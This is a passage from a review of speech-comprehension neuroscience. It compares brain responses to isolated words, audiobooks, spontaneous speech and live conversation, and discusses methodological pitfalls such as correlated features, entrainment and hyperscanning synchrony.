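Gaston and colleagues suggest that listeners narrow down the possible words early only when they have a reason to. In a list, they can wait for the pause. In a story, the next word follows at once, and identifying the current word helps them recognise it. On this view, part of word recognition depends on the situation. The pause may not be the whole explanation, since an earlier study used three-word phrases without pauses and found no entropy effect once it controlled for surprisal. The list and story groups also had different tasks, and only one person was in both. The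 list contained only words with a single meaningful part, such as "dog" but not "dogs", which may give listeners less reason to identify a word piece by piece.

### Word meaning with and without context

Deniz, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Representations during Language Comprehension Are Affected by Context*, varied the amount of context in smaller steps. Four people read words one at a time in an fMRI scanner, so the results may not all apply to listening. The words all came from the same set of autobiographical stories and were shown in random order, in blocks with related meanings, in separate sentences or in whole stories.

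The researchers represented each word's meaning by how often it occurs near each of 985 common words. For each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, they fitted a model that predicted the fMRI signal from these numbers, then tested it on material they had not used to fit it. They also showed some material twice to see which voxels responded consistently. The table gives the number of voxels that passed each test, for participants 1 to 4 in order.

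| Material | Repeatable response | Response predicted from meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 256; 1,198; 0; 0 | 0; 0; 0; 0 |
| Blocks of related words | 324; 1,613; 1,201; 0 | 708; 0; 0; 0 |
| Sentences | 4,225; 11,697; 2,359; 7,251 | 1,566; 2,581; 0; 0 |
| Stories | 7,622; 8,062; 7,059; 2,931 | 4,745; 7,355; 7,786; 1,757 |

Single words produced little repeatable activity of any kind, and no model can predict noise, so the zeros for single words don't show that the brain hardly processes a word's meaning without context. Older studies did find responses to isolated words in several regions. Deniz and colleagues attribute such differences largely to method, since many older studies, for instance, averaged over neighbouring voxels and across people.

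The comparison between sentences and stories is more convincing. Participant 4 had more than twice as many repeatable voxels for sentences as for stories, yet the model could predict no voxels from meaning in the sentences and 1,757 in the stories. Participant 2 showed the same pattern less strongly, and a weak signal in the sentence data can't easily explain either result.

Context may also change which meanings a voxel responds to. In the two participants whose data allowed the comparison, the correlation between weights estimated from sentences and from stories averaged 0.34 and 0.32 across voxels. Two noisy estimates of identical weights would also correlate below 1, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference is real. A more practical test used weights from one kind of material to predict responses to stories. Weights from single words predicted these responses only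 in scattered voxels. Weights from sentences did so in parts of the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes, though less widely than weights from the stories themselves.

A much larger body of data supports a difference of degree. *The Role of the Right Language Network and the Multiple-Demand Network*, a meta-analysis of 561 imaging studies, found that sentences and stories activated the front of both temporal lobes more strongly than single words or word pairs did. Some regions towards the back of the left hemisphere responded more strongly to single words and word pairs. Other areas responded to both.

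### The tuning of single neurons

Similar changes also occur in animals. Researchers describe an auditory neuron by a set of weights, much like a TRF, that relates its firing to the recent strength of the sound at each frequency. In *Differences between Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields Derived from Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, Laudanski, Edeline and Huetz (2012) estimated these weights twice for the same neurons in the auditory cortex, once with an artificial rippling sound and once with calls of the animal's own species. They matched the two kinds of sound for average power, frequency range and speed of fluctuation.

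The artificial sounds gave significant weights for 68 per cent of neurons and the calls for 62 per cent. For many neurons, the two sets of weights gave different preferred frequencies and response speeds. Some difference would arise even if a neuron's tuning never changed, because each estimate comes from limited data and different sounds. The researchers simulated neurons with fixed, linear tuning to see how much difference to expect, and the real neurons' weights differed by more. *Recent advances in understanding the auditory cortex*, a review, reports that several other studies found differences between natural and synthetic sounds. A neuron's weights therefore partly reflect the sounds the researcher chose.

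### Effects of the task

Experiments with isolated words and experiments with continuous speech rarely differ only in the material. People who hear single words usually have a task, such as pressing a button, while people who hear a story often just listen. Some differences that seem to come from the speech may therefore come from the task.

The brain's multiple demand network is a set of regions, largely in the frontal and parietal lobes, that respond to many kinds of demanding task. Diachek and colleagues (2020) examined it in data from 481 people. *The neural correlates of novel versus familiar metaphors in healthy young adults* summarises their finding that the network responded strongly when people had an explicit task, such as judging whether a sentence was plausible, but not when they only listened or read. The language regions responded equally in both cases.

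*The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the task but not the material. Fifty-two people read sentences and lists of made-up words under six conditions, from reading with no task to answering questions about meaning. The same language regions responded to sentences in all six, somewhat more strongly when the task concerned meaning. The multiple demand network responded to both sentences and made-up words whenever there was a task. An experimenter who saw this activity only in a word task might well mistake it for part of language processing and be puzzled by its absence during a story.

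Some listening is demanding even without a task. According to *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, the multiple demand network also responds when people listen to speech in noise, to accented speech or to a language they know imperfectly. In people with cochlear implants, it responds to speech even in a quiet room.

### Learning to hear with an implant

A cochlear implant bypasses damaged cells in the inner ear and stimulates the auditory nerve directly. The signal is much less detailed than in normal hearing, and the brain has to learn to interpret it. One earlier study found that the brain's response to simple tones improved over the first eight weeks of use, then stopped improving. Another found no clear trend across its participants.

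In *Longitudinal adaptations in neural and behavioral systems following hearing restoration*, Mo, Alain and Dimitrijevic (2026) used stories instead. They recorded EEG while 19 adults listened to a children's audiobook, played either alone or with other stories coming from both sides. They did this on the day each participant's implant was switched on and again after 3, 6 and 12 months. An early peak in the TRF for the audiobook grew over the first three months and again up to six months, but did not change significantly after that. Time since activation accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation in the size of the peak.

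Mo and colleagues suggest that tones mainly test the early processing of sound, while following a story also requires attention and the ability to separate voices. Tracking of the audiobook increased more than tracking of the competing stories, which fits this idea. But the response to the audiobook changed similarly over time when it played alone, so competing voices don't seem to explain why adaptation was slower than with tones.

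The evidence that the material matters is weaker here than in the studies of words. The researchers didn't record responses to simple sounds, so the contrast relies on different patients from other studies. They couldn't tell exactly when improvement stopped because visits were months apart. They also had no comparison group, so part of the change could come from familiarity with the procedure.

### Audiobooks and spontaneous speech

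Audiobooks are only partly natural, because their sentences are written and edited before being read aloud. People who speak without a script hesitate, start again and leave sentences unfinished. In *Structure building is more incremental during comprehension of spontaneous speech*, Coopmans, Giglio and Hagoort (2025) used fMRI to scan 30 Dutch speakers while they listened to both audiobook stories and recordings of a person's unscripted answers to questions such as "What is your favorite food?"

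The researchers counted how many grammatical phrases began and ended at each word. In "the old dog slept", the word "the" opens a phrase and "dog" closes it. Brain activity should rise at words that open phrases if listeners build a sentence's structure early, or at words that close them if listeners wait until a phrase is complete.

In two of the three language regions tested, activity rose at words that opened phrases, and it rose more in spontaneous speech than in audiobooks. At words that closed phrases, activity fell in all three regions for both kinds of speech. Listeners therefore seem to build structure early in both, and more strongly when the speech is unscripted. Spontaneous speech also produced more activity overall, and Coopmans and colleagues suggest that it may have taken more effort or held people's attention better. However, the recordings also differed in subject matter,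 which may have affected how closely people listened, and the conference abstract doesn't include effect sizes.

### Which findings generalised

The findings that generalised best concern which properties of speech affect the brain. Infants start responding to phonetic categories in nursery rhymes at roughly the age that studies of isolated sounds had suggested. An unexpected phoneme affects adults' brain activity whether they hear it in a word list or an audiobook. The grouping of vowels and consonants also carried over to conversation, though in only one person.

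The size, extent and timing of responses depended more on the material. Uncertainty about a word had a clear effect only in connected speech, responses to meaning were more widespread in stories than in sentences, and unscripted speech strengthened the response to grammar. An effect found with isolated words is therefore a fairly good reason to look for the same process in a story, but a poor guide to how large the effect will be. Failing to find an effect with isolated words is even weaker evidence, because the process may begin only when the words connect, as the results for uncertainty show.

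## What can controlled stimuli show that natural speech cannot?

Controlled stimuli can show which property of a sound caused a brain response, which is hard to tell from natural speech because its properties vary together. Neuroscientists disagree about how serious this problem is, and some of the clearest arguments come from research on vision.

### The case for each kind of stimulus

Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, argue that researchers can't understand how the brain handles everyday sights without knowing how neurons respond to them. *Keep it real* goes further and argues that, outside the laboratory, the information a listener needs always comes mixed with things she doesn't need, such as the speaker's accent. An experiment that holds the accent constant removes the need to separate the two, and may hide how the brain does it.

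The essay also draws on the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who accused psychologists of a double standard. They sample participants so that their results will apply to other people, but they don't sample stimuli, so their results may not apply to other situations. Brunswik wanted experiments in which properties occur together as often as they do in ordinary life.

*In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) defends artificial stimuli with evidence from the primary visual cortex. An early model treated each neuron there as a filter that responds to patterns of a certain shape in a certain place. Later experiments found several effects the model left out. For example, neurons adjust their sensitivity to contrast, and a pattern just outside the area a neuron responds to can suppress its response. Researchers discovered all of these effects with artificial patterns such as bars and gratings,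 not with natural images.

Their main objection to natural images is that the features in them are correlated. If a neuron fires when a feature appears, it may be responding to that feature or to another that usually comes with it. And if a model fails to predict the response to a natural scene, researchers can't tell from the scene what the model is missing. To find out, they need a stimulus designed to test a particular idea.

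*Keep it real* accepts controlled experiments as tests of hypotheses, and Rust and Movshon accept natural scenes as the final test of a model, but they disagree about where the hypotheses should come from. *Keep it real* cites an estimate that researchers understand only 10 to 20 per cent of how the primary visual cortex normally works. The source of that estimate blamed this partly on a biased choice of stimuli. Rust and Movshon argue that models predict responses to natural scenes badly because researchers keep fitting an early version of the model that leaves out the known additions. Nobody could yet fit the full model to a single neuron, so the evidence couldn't settle the disagreement.

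Rust and Movshon also accept that natural stimuli may be the only way to begin in brain areas whose workings are unknown. Much of the brain's language system is less well understood than the primary visual cortex, so their argument for controlled stimuli is weaker for speech, although their point about correlated features still applies fully.

### When properties vary together

Suppose a story contains 50 vowels and 50 consonants, and that most of the vowels are loud and most of the consonants are quiet. Suppose also that a brain area responds with 10 units to any loud sound and 0 to any quiet one, whether or not it is a vowel.

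| Sound | Number in the story | Number in a controlled experiment | Response to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud vowel | 45 | 25 | 10 |
| Quiet vowel | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Loud consonant | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| Quiet consonant | 45 | 25 | 0 |

In the story, the average response is 9 to vowels and 1 to consonants, so the area seems to tell them apart. In the controlled experiment, both averages are 5 and the false difference disappears.

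In the story, regression can correct for this by comparing vowels and consonants that are equally loud. But the correction depends on the ten quiet vowels and loud consonants, and it works only if the researcher has measured the right acoustic property. If the area responds to how suddenly a sound begins, but the researcher measured only loudness, knowing which sounds are vowels may still improve the predictions.

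Speakers also tend to pronounce unexpected words more carefully, so a response to clearer sound can look like a response to surprise.

### Phoneme categories or acoustics?

Di Liberto, O'Sullivan and Lalor (2015), in *Low-Frequency Cortical Entrainment to Speech Reflects Phoneme-Level Processing*, predicted EEG from a spectrogram, which shows how strong the sound is in each frequency band over time. The predictions improved when they added articulatory features, which describe how a speaker produces each phoneme. By the same reasoning as in the nursery-rhyme study, they concluded that EEG reflects phoneme categories as well as acoustics. Khalighinejad, Cruzatto da Silva and Mesgarani (2017), in *Dynamic Encoding of Acoustic Features in Neural Responses to Continuous Speech*, averaged the EEG after each phoneme and found that the responses grouped by phonetic features.

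Daube, Ince and Gross (2019), in *Simple Acoustic Features Can Explain Phoneme-Based Predictions of Cortical Responses to Speech*, looked for a simpler explanation. They recorded MEG from 24 people listening to a 55-minute story. Adding articulatory features to the spectrogram improved the predictions, as in the 2015 study. They then tried other additions, including acoustic edges (sudden increases in the sound), measured in each frequency band. The table shows how much each addition raised the correlation between predicted and recorded activity.

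| Added to the spectrogram | Increase in correlation |
|---|---|
| When each phoneme begins, but not which phoneme it is | 0.008 |
| Articulatory features | 0.009 |
| Acoustic edges | 0.017 |
| Acoustic edges and articulatory features | 0.018 |

Most of the benefit of articulatory features therefore came from the timing of phonemes rather than their identity. Acoustic edges did better than articulatory features, which added almost nothing once edges were included. Existing EEG recordings from 13 people gave the same result. Articulatory features raised the correlation by 0.003 and edges raised it by about 0.008, while the two together raised it only 0.001 more than edges alone.

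Daube and colleagues also showed that researchers can identify types of phoneme from a signal that contains no phoneme categories. They fitted a model that used only the speech envelope, generated artificial MEG from it, and could tell vowels, nasals and two other types of consonant apart in the result. The real recordings contained no further information about these four types. Being able to tell phonemes apart in brain activity is therefore weak evidence that the brain has categorised them.

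Categories could still have an effect. Daube and colleagues accept that another analysis might find one, and their EEG results changed when they prepared the spectrogram in a way closer to the 2015 study's. They also modelled only one location in each hemisphere, so they could have missed categories represented elsewhere.

Di Liberto and Ip call the criticism justified, because no analysis can include every acoustic property. Di Liberto led the 2015 study, so their review is partly a defence of it. They point to later studies in which the phonetic measure was related to comprehension, proficiency in the language and awareness of speech sounds. If everyone hears the same recording, differences in the sound can't explain differences between listeners. But people who understand more may also pay closer attention, which could strengthen their response to acoustic edges. The infant results described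 earlier are harder to explain this way, because the phonetic measure grew with age but tracking of the sound did not.

*Phonemic segmentation of narrative speech in human cerebral cortex*, an fMRI study, subtracts the activity predicted by the sound's power and by the number of phonemes before looking for phoneme processing. The number of phonemes predicted activity in several regions beyond the primary auditory cortex, so without this step a researcher could mistake a response to the mere presence of speech for a response to particular phonemes.

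A phoneme keeps its usual acoustics even when a word is presented alone, so an experimenter has to separate the two deliberately. *Dynamic Time-Locking Mechanism in the Cortical Representation of Spoken Words* reports that researchers could better identify which word a person had heard when they combined the word's spectrogram with its phonemes. It acknowledges that Daube and colleagues' explanation may apply to this result too.

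### Do brain rhythms come from the brain or the speech?

While people listen to speech, activity in the auditory cortex rises and falls about four to eight times a second, close to the rate of syllables. This neural tracking is compatible with two explanations. According to the entrainment hypothesis, the brain generates the rhythm itself and shifts it to match the speech. The alternative is that the brain responds separately to each acoustic edge, and the responses are rhythmic because the edges are.

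A rhythm the brain generates should continue for a while after an edge in speech, as a swing keeps moving after a push. Akkol and colleagues (2025) found that activity recorded inside the skull lasted more than one cycle after such edges, and took this as evidence of entrainment. *Do Not Forget the Stimulus* (López-Madrona, Pesnot Lerousseau and Morillon, 2026) repeated the analysis on the envelope of the same speech recordings, without any brain data.

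The analysis uses phase, the point a rhythm has reached in its cycle. If φ<sub>n</sub> is the phase at a fixed delay after edge *n*, and there are *N* edges, the consistency of the phase is:

*C* = |(1/*N*) Σ<sub>n</sub> e<sup>iφ<sub>n</sub></sup>|

*C* is 1 if the phase is the same after every edge and close to 0 if the phases are random. A brain rhythm that continued after each edge would keep *C* high for several cycles.

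Between 4 and 8 Hz, the speech envelope showed almost the same pattern as the brain. Syllables come at fairly regular intervals, so one edge in the envelope makes another likely about a fifth of a second later. A sound file has no internal rhythm to entrain, so the lasting pattern in the brain is not good evidence that the brain has one.

The result doesn't rule out entrainment either, and López-Madrona and colleagues report no statistical measure of how well the two patterns match. They also warn that a pattern found in the brain but not in the sound isn't proof of entrainment. Ordinary responses may still have produced it, so researchers need to model those responses explicitly.

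Altering the speech allows a stronger test. Oganian, Kojima and colleagues (2020), in *Phase alignment of low-frequency neural activity to the amplitude envelope of speech*, played speech at normal and slower speeds. Both hypotheses predict similar brain activity at normal speed, but their predictions differ for slower speech because its edges are further apart. The MEG recordings fit separate responses to edges better than an internal rhythm.

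### When controlled speech is too regular

Controlled speech can create the opposite problem by adding regularity that everyday speech lacks. In *Cortical entrainment*, Alexandrou, Saarinen and colleagues (2018) point out that most evidence for entrainment came from isolated sentences, which speakers produced at an unusually steady rate and listeners heard repeatedly.

A collection of 1,000 six-word sentences had a strong rhythm at about three to four cycles a second, while spontaneous speech from 20 people had no clear peak at any rate. People's habitual speaking rates range from 3.5 to 6.2 syllables a second, and one person's rate can change within five seconds. Spontaneous speech also had less sudden edges than text read aloud. Steady rhythm and sharp edges make strong, regular brain responses more likely, so experiments with these sentences probably overstate how closely the brain follows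 ordinary speech.

In an MEG study, Alexandrou and colleagues played spontaneous speech at slow, normal and fast rates to 20 people. The low-frequency rhythms in the left auditory cortex didn't shift with the speaking rate, although one version of entrainment theory predicts that they should. The group later found a weak relation between brain activity and spontaneous speech. Entrainment may be weak in everyday listening, or its frequency may change as the speaker speeds up and slows down, which standard methods would miss.

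### Does the brain activate a word before hearing it?

Some of the evidence for prediction from the previous section faces a similar objection. Researchers had found that a word's embedding could predict brain activity up to two seconds before the word began, and more accurately for predictable words. This seemed to show that the brain activates a word in advance.

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, also found both effects in MEG. They found them again when they replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the speech, which can't predict anything. The effects can appear without prediction because neighbouring words carry information about each other. For example, "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so the embedding of "Holmes" can help predict the brain's response to "Sherlock" even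 if the listener expects nothing.

Removing repeated word pairs, or removing information about neighbouring words from the embeddings, did not eliminate the effects in the sound. In one data set, where the speech was less natural, the sound did not show the advantage for predictable words. The brain may well predict words, but this method can't yet separate prediction from the structure of language.

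### Choosing among language models

Researchers who use embeddings or surprisal must also choose a language model to calculate them. Di Liberto and Ip warn against reporting a good result from one model without mentioning the five that failed before it. If six models are all useless and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing a significance test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. With 20 models it is 64 per cent. Real models resemble each other, so the true figures would usually be lower, but each model also has many layers to choose from, which creates more chances for a false positive.

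Testing on new data doesn't remove this risk if the team uses the results to pick the model. The published literature can then become misleading too, because each study reports a different successful model and readers never learn that the same models failed elsewhere. Di Liberto and Ip recommend that researchers have a strong reason for choosing a model before they begin, such as its use in an earlier study, and that they report the models that failed. Shared data would let others check whether a model works across tasks and listeners.

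### Combining the two approaches

Some researchers start with natural sounds and change only what they want to test. *General Auditory and Speech-Specific Contributions to Cortical Envelope Tracking* describes experiments with "chimeras", which combine the envelope of one piece of speech with the content of another. Listeners' brains tracked the envelope even when it didn't belong to the words. Much of the tracking therefore comes from general processing of sound. Tracking was also stronger when the speech was easier to understand, which suggests a smaller contribution specific to speech. Experiments with ordinary speech couldn't separate these contributions, because its envelope always belongs to its words.

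*Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations* (2018) tests a model of hearing. For each natural sound, the researchers created an artificial one that should produce the same response if the model is right. In the primary auditory cortex, fMRI responses to the two sets were nearly the same. In regions further along, including those that respond selectively to speech, they differed greatly. The model's failure in these regions was harder to see from its predictions for natural sounds, because in those sounds the features it included were correlated with others it lacked.

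Alexandrou and colleagues propose comparing spontaneous speech with the same words read aloud from a transcript. The content would stay the same, but the rhythm and edges would change.

Another option is to give the same person a controlled test and then a natural one, as Orepić and colleagues did with isolated words and conversation. They adjusted the isolated words to the same length and loudness, so overall differences in either could not explain the groupings of vowels and consonants. The conversation lacked this control but produced the same groupings. The dispute over phoneme categories remains open because vowels made with the tongue high also sound different from those made with it low.

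## What changes when the listener takes part in the conversation?

A person in a conversation has to plan a reply while her partner is still speaking, start it at the right moment and adapt it to her partner. She also hears her own voice. Someone listening to an audiobook does none of this, so experiments with recorded speech can't show how the brain does it.

### Planning a reply while listening

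The most common gap between one person's turn and the next is about 200 ms, yet people need at least 600 ms to name a familiar object. According to *Forgotten Little Words*, a paper on turn-taking, two or more people talk at once less than 5 per cent of the time, so interruptions don't explain the short gaps. People must therefore start planning their replies while the other person is still talking, but researchers disagree about how early. Planning early makes a prompt reply more likely, but it means doing more of the planning while trying to understand the other person.

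*Neural signatures of response planning occur midway through an incoming question* (Bögels, Magyari and Levinson, 2015) used quiz questions to test when listeners start preparing an answer. One version of a question asked which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies, so a listener could think of James Bond halfway through. The other version put "007" at the end. In both, the EEG became more positive about half a second after "007" began, and alpha activity, a rhythm of about ten cycles a second, weakened. These effects shrank or disappeared when people only had to remember the questions, which suggests that they came from preparing an answer.

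The quiz questions were recordings designed to contain one decisive clue, and the answers were single nouns. Bögels (2020), in *Neural correlates of turn-taking in the wild*, looked for the same effects in informal interviews about people's studies and interests. The analysis included 46 Dutch speakers, each interviewed for about seven minutes. The interviewer asked eight scripted questions and an average of 23 spontaneous ones. Afterwards, two raters marked the word in each question at which the participant could have started planning an answer. They agreed on 78 per cent of the questions and settled the others by discussion.

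The marked word usually came about a third of the way through the question, and on average 1.4 seconds before the end. People replied about 0.14 seconds sooner for each standard deviation of extra planning time. The EEG also became more positive about 400 ms after the marked word began than it did after another word from the same question. This difference remained when Bögels matched the two sets of words for frequency, type and position. It was roughly 2 microvolts, compared with at least 3 or 4 in the controlled experiments. The drop in alpha activity disappeared with the matched words, so of the two effects found in the quiz, only the positive shift clearly appeared here too.

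The interviews had no condition in which people heard the questions without having to answer. A word that reveals where a question is going might also affect someone who only overhears it, so the case that the positive voltage reflects planning still depends on the quiz experiment.

Early planning may also make people listen less closely. Bögels, Casillas and Levinson (2018), in *Planning versus comprehension in turn-taking*, compared the N400 brain response to expected and unexpected words in questions. Among people who replied quickly, the difference was smaller once they could start planning their answers. An N400 measured during silent listening may therefore overstate how fully the same person processes the end of a question before answering it.

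Recent work suggests that different parts of the preparation happen at different times. *Two Interacting Neural Processes Support Speech Planning during Naturalistic Conversation*, a preprint from May 2026, used EEG from pairs of people talking face to face. More than a second before a person spoke, their brain activity already carried information about how long they would speak. Information about when they would start appeared only in a shorter period, partly around the end of the partner's turn. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* also separates early planning from the later preparation of the mouth to speak. People may therefore decide early on roughly what to say and prepare to say it later, which would explain some of the earlier disagreement.

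### Hearing one's own voice

The brain usually responds less to a person's own voice than to other sounds. The standard explanation is that the brain predicts the sound from a copy of the command to speak, then subtracts the prediction from what the ears receive. Most of the evidence came from people pronouncing single vowels or syllables, and most studies found that the response weakened but did not disappear.

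Gonzalez, Nieto and colleagues studied this effect in unscripted conversation (*Speech-induced suppression during natural dialogues*, 2024). Pairs of Spanish speakers sat on either side of an opaque curtain and worked together to put an object in the right place on a screen. Each person had a microphone, so the researchers could fit separate TRFs to the two voices. They analysed EEG from 18 people.

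When people listened to their partner, the correlation between predicted and recorded EEG averaged 0.37 in the 4–8 Hz band. When they spoke, their own voice predicted their EEG no better than background noise did during silence. Even when both people spoke at once, the EEG tracked the partner's voice much more strongly than the person's own, though this comparison had only about 5 per cent as much data.

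A correlation of 0.37 is far above the usual values for EEG, but it doesn't show that conversation strengthens neural tracking. Gonzalez and colleagues analysed narrow frequency bands, and they acknowledge that this could explain part of the increase over earlier studies.

Gonzalez and colleagues describe the suppression of the response to the person's own voice as total, but their statistical tests didn't provide enough evidence that this response was the same as in silence, so a small response may remain. Muscle activity from speaking also contaminates EEG, although it would be more likely to create a false relation to the person's own voice than to hide a real one. The experiment compared each person's voice with the partner's but didn't play back recordings of the person's own speech, so part of the difference could come from attention, as they acknowledge. Still, a large part of what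 people hear in conversation is their own speech, and the TRF for an audiobook would poorly predict how their brains respond to it.

### Recording two brains at once

Gonzalez and colleagues recorded both partners' brain activity at the same time, a method called hyperscanning. Researchers can do this with EEG, MEG, fMRI or functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to measure blood oxygen near the brain's surface. *The promises and pitfalls of functional magnetic resonance imaging hyperscanning* describes the usual arrangement, in which participants use separate devices and interact through an audio link, a video feed or a shared digital platform.

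Many hyperscanning studies measure how closely activity in the two brains rises and falls together. The main problem is that two brains can appear synchronised because both receive the same sound. Suppose the signals from two people, A and B, are:

*x*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) = *s*(*t*) + *n*<sub>A</sub>(*t*)

*x*<sub>B</sub>(*t*) = *s*(*t*) + *n*<sub>B</sub>(*t*)

Here *s* is the response to the sound, which is the same in both people, and *n* is everything else, which is unrelated and equally variable in each. The correlation between the signals is then:

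*r* = Var(*s*) / (Var(*s*) + Var(*n*))

If the sound accounts for a fifth of the variation in each signal, the correlation between them is 0.2, even if A and B heard the same recording on different days and never met. Synchrony alone is therefore not evidence of interaction. *Neural synchrony is shaped by both relationship type and task demands* (Dolan, 2025) reports research in which passively sharing an experience sometimes aligned two brains more than active cooperation did.

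As a control, researchers often compare real pairs with "pseudo-pairs" made by shuffling the participants. In *Having a chat and then watching a movie*, a 2024 fNIRS study, 27 pairs of adults who knew each other watched two cartoon episodes, with a conversation on unrelated topics in between. Real pairs were more synchronised in two brain regions than pseudo-pairs. The cartoons alone can't explain this difference, because the members of pseudo-pairs had seen the same ones, though at different times. But the researchers did not correct the result for the number of comparisons they made, so it could be a false positive.

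Pseudo-pairs, which match people from different conversations, are much less useful in free conversation because the two people hear different words. Real partners hear the same words, so they would be more synchronised even if the shared sound were the only cause of synchrony.

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the effect of a conversation afterwards. In *Consensus building conversation leads to neural alignment* (2024), participants watched film clips in a scanner, talked in groups, then were scanned again while watching the same clips and new ones. Brain activity became more similar within groups that had reached a consensus. Every group saw the same clips, so the clips can't explain why activity became more similar in some groups than in others. However, the scans show only the effects that remained after the conversation, not what happened during it.

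A third option is to include the sound both partners hear as a set of features in a regression, then check whether features of the language still predict brain activity. This controls only for the acoustic properties that researchers have measured, as in the dispute over phoneme categories.

### Following words from speaker to listener

In *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain*, Zada, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) used embeddings from the language model GPT-2 to examine what speakers and listeners share. They recorded five pairs of epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull during free, face-to-face conversations. For each person, they fitted one model to the words spoken and another to the words heard. The embeddings predicted the speaker's brain activity best about 300 ms before a word began, and the listener's about 250 ms after.

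The researchers then used the model fitted to the speaker's brain to predict activity in the listener's. The match was best between the speaker's activity about 425 ms before a word began and the listener's about 125 ms after. Directly correlating activity in the two brains gave a stronger relation, but it wasn't tied to particular words. Embeddings that reflected a word's context worked better than embeddings that were the same wherever the word appeared. An untrained version of GPT-2 did much worse, and random numbers gave a correlation near zero.

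The links between neighbouring words that Schönmann and colleagues warned about probably affect these results too, but they can't easily explain the difference in timing. The speaker and listener process the same words in the same order, yet the peak comes before the word in the speaker's brain and after it in the listener's.

The finding is also expected, since people must prepare a word before they say it and can recognise it only once they hear it. The main achievement was detecting this sequence in unscripted conversations. The finding doesn't show that interaction changed how either brain processed the words, because the brain of someone who overheard the conversation might have responded in the same way as the listener's.

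Researchers can also simplify the experiment by recording brain activity from only one of the two speakers. Di Liberto and Ip give the example of Goldstein and colleagues (2025), who related brain activity in everyday conversations to a model's embeddings of sound, speech and language. This design avoids having to synchronise two brain recordings or cancel a session when one participant drops out. Researchers can still compare speaking with listening, but they can't relate one partner's brain activity to the other's.

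### From a story to a conversation

In *Linguistic coupling between neural systems for speech production and comprehension*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2026) compared the same people's brain activity during a story and a conversation. They used fMRI to scan 30 pairs, who discussed ten topics in five sessions of about six minutes each. In a separate scan, participants listened to a 13-minute story.

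Models fitted to the story predicted some brain activity during the conversations, both when people listened and when they spoke. Models fitted to other parts of the conversations did better, by 41 per cent for listening and 49 per cent for speaking. They still did better when the amounts of data were equal. The story models did worst in frontal language areas. Responses to a story therefore only partly predict responses in conversation, even in the same person.

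Taking part may not be the only reason for the gap. The story also differed from the conversations in its words and style, and the conversation models benefited from data from the same scanning session. Researchers could separate these causes by having other people listen to recordings of the conversations. Some evidence suggests that dialogue alone makes little difference. Di Liberto and Ip report from their own research that EEG responses to recorded monologue and dialogue are similar in timing and location, although tracking is stronger for dialogue, perhaps because it is more engaging.

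Zada and colleagues also tested whether speaking and listening depend on the same features of language. They attribute 80 per cent of their models' predictive performance to weights common to both. Recordings from inside the skull seem to conflict with this. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists use brain implants and AI to map language processing* describes a study of 14 epilepsy patients in natural conversation. Cai, one of the researchers, says in The Transmitter's *AI model helps decode brain activity underlying conversation* that very few electrodes responded selectively to both speaking and listening. Each point in an fMRI scan covers many neurons, so separate groups for speaking and listening could look like one shared group.

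The coupling between partners' brains was strongest on the right side and near the midline, including areas linked to understanding other people. The researchers suggest that live conversation engages these areas more than recorded speech does. They found little coupling in the language areas on the left, where the 2023 study had found it. That study analysed only electrodes on the left, so it could not have detected coupling on the right. fMRI may also be too slow to follow short turns.

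The conversations weren't entirely natural either. Partners couldn't see each other, and the speaker pressed a button to hand over the turn, so the listener didn't have to judge when the speaker would finish. Having to make that judgement is one difference between conversation and listening.

### Friends and strangers

People also adapt to their partner during a conversation. Speer, Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and colleagues (2024) used fMRI to scan 60 pairs in *Hyperscanning shows friends explore and strangers converge in conversation*. Strangers became more alike in brain activity and language over time, while friends grew less alike. Di Liberto and Ip suggest that strangers look for common ground, whereas friends already have it and explore more varied topics. Strangers enjoyed a conversation more when it resembled those between friends.

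Greater synchrony is therefore not a reliable sign of better communication. But the brain results don't necessarily show a separate process of adapting to a partner. If strangers keep to fewer topics, their brains may become more alike because they are thinking about the same things. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign people to be friends or strangers, and friends may differ from strangers in other ways, such as how relaxed they feel. Still, it seems clear that the change depends on who is talking to whom, which a test of either person alone could not reveal.

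### Hype or leap?

Di Liberto and Ip conclude that the move to studying social interaction is probably partly hype and partly a leap forward. Some of the enthusiasm comes from new technology, such as portable EEG and easier hyperscanning, but ideas about how to use it remain "scattered and often blurry". Conversation adds many influences that are hard to control, from trust to social anxiety, and it isn't yet clear that TRFs can separate them all. Having so many possible factors and analyses also makes false positives more likely. Measures of synchrony may combine several kinds of alignment without showing which one matters.

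Di Liberto and Ip think the major advance would come from studying things that hardly exist without a partner, such as the way people adjust their speech to each other and the effects of anxiety and bias on a conversation. Researchers could then study how these develop over a lifetime and how they differ in people who find social communication difficult. Di Liberto and Ip are less sure that interaction will transform research on topics already studied with audiobooks, such as how the brain processes sounds and words, where it may only add detail.

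The results so far fit this division. Studies of planning and of people's own voices have measured processes that an audiobook doesn't engage. The story models fail to predict much of the brain activity in conversation, which is a good reason to study conversation directly. The evidence for word-by-word coupling between brains mostly shows that such coupling can be measured. Di Liberto and Ip call for clear hypotheses, larger samples, replication and shared data to take the work further, all of which matter more when no two participants have the same conversation.

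## Do tests of single words predict how people manage in everyday talk?

Single-word tests predict moderately well which people will manage better in connected speech, but they predict poorly how well any one person will manage. The brain studies described so far can't show this because they compare responses to different kinds of speech and rarely score how well people do. The human evidence most like a language-model benchmark comes from clinics and workplaces, where people take a short test and then talk, listen or work for the rest of the day.

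### Naming pictures and finding words

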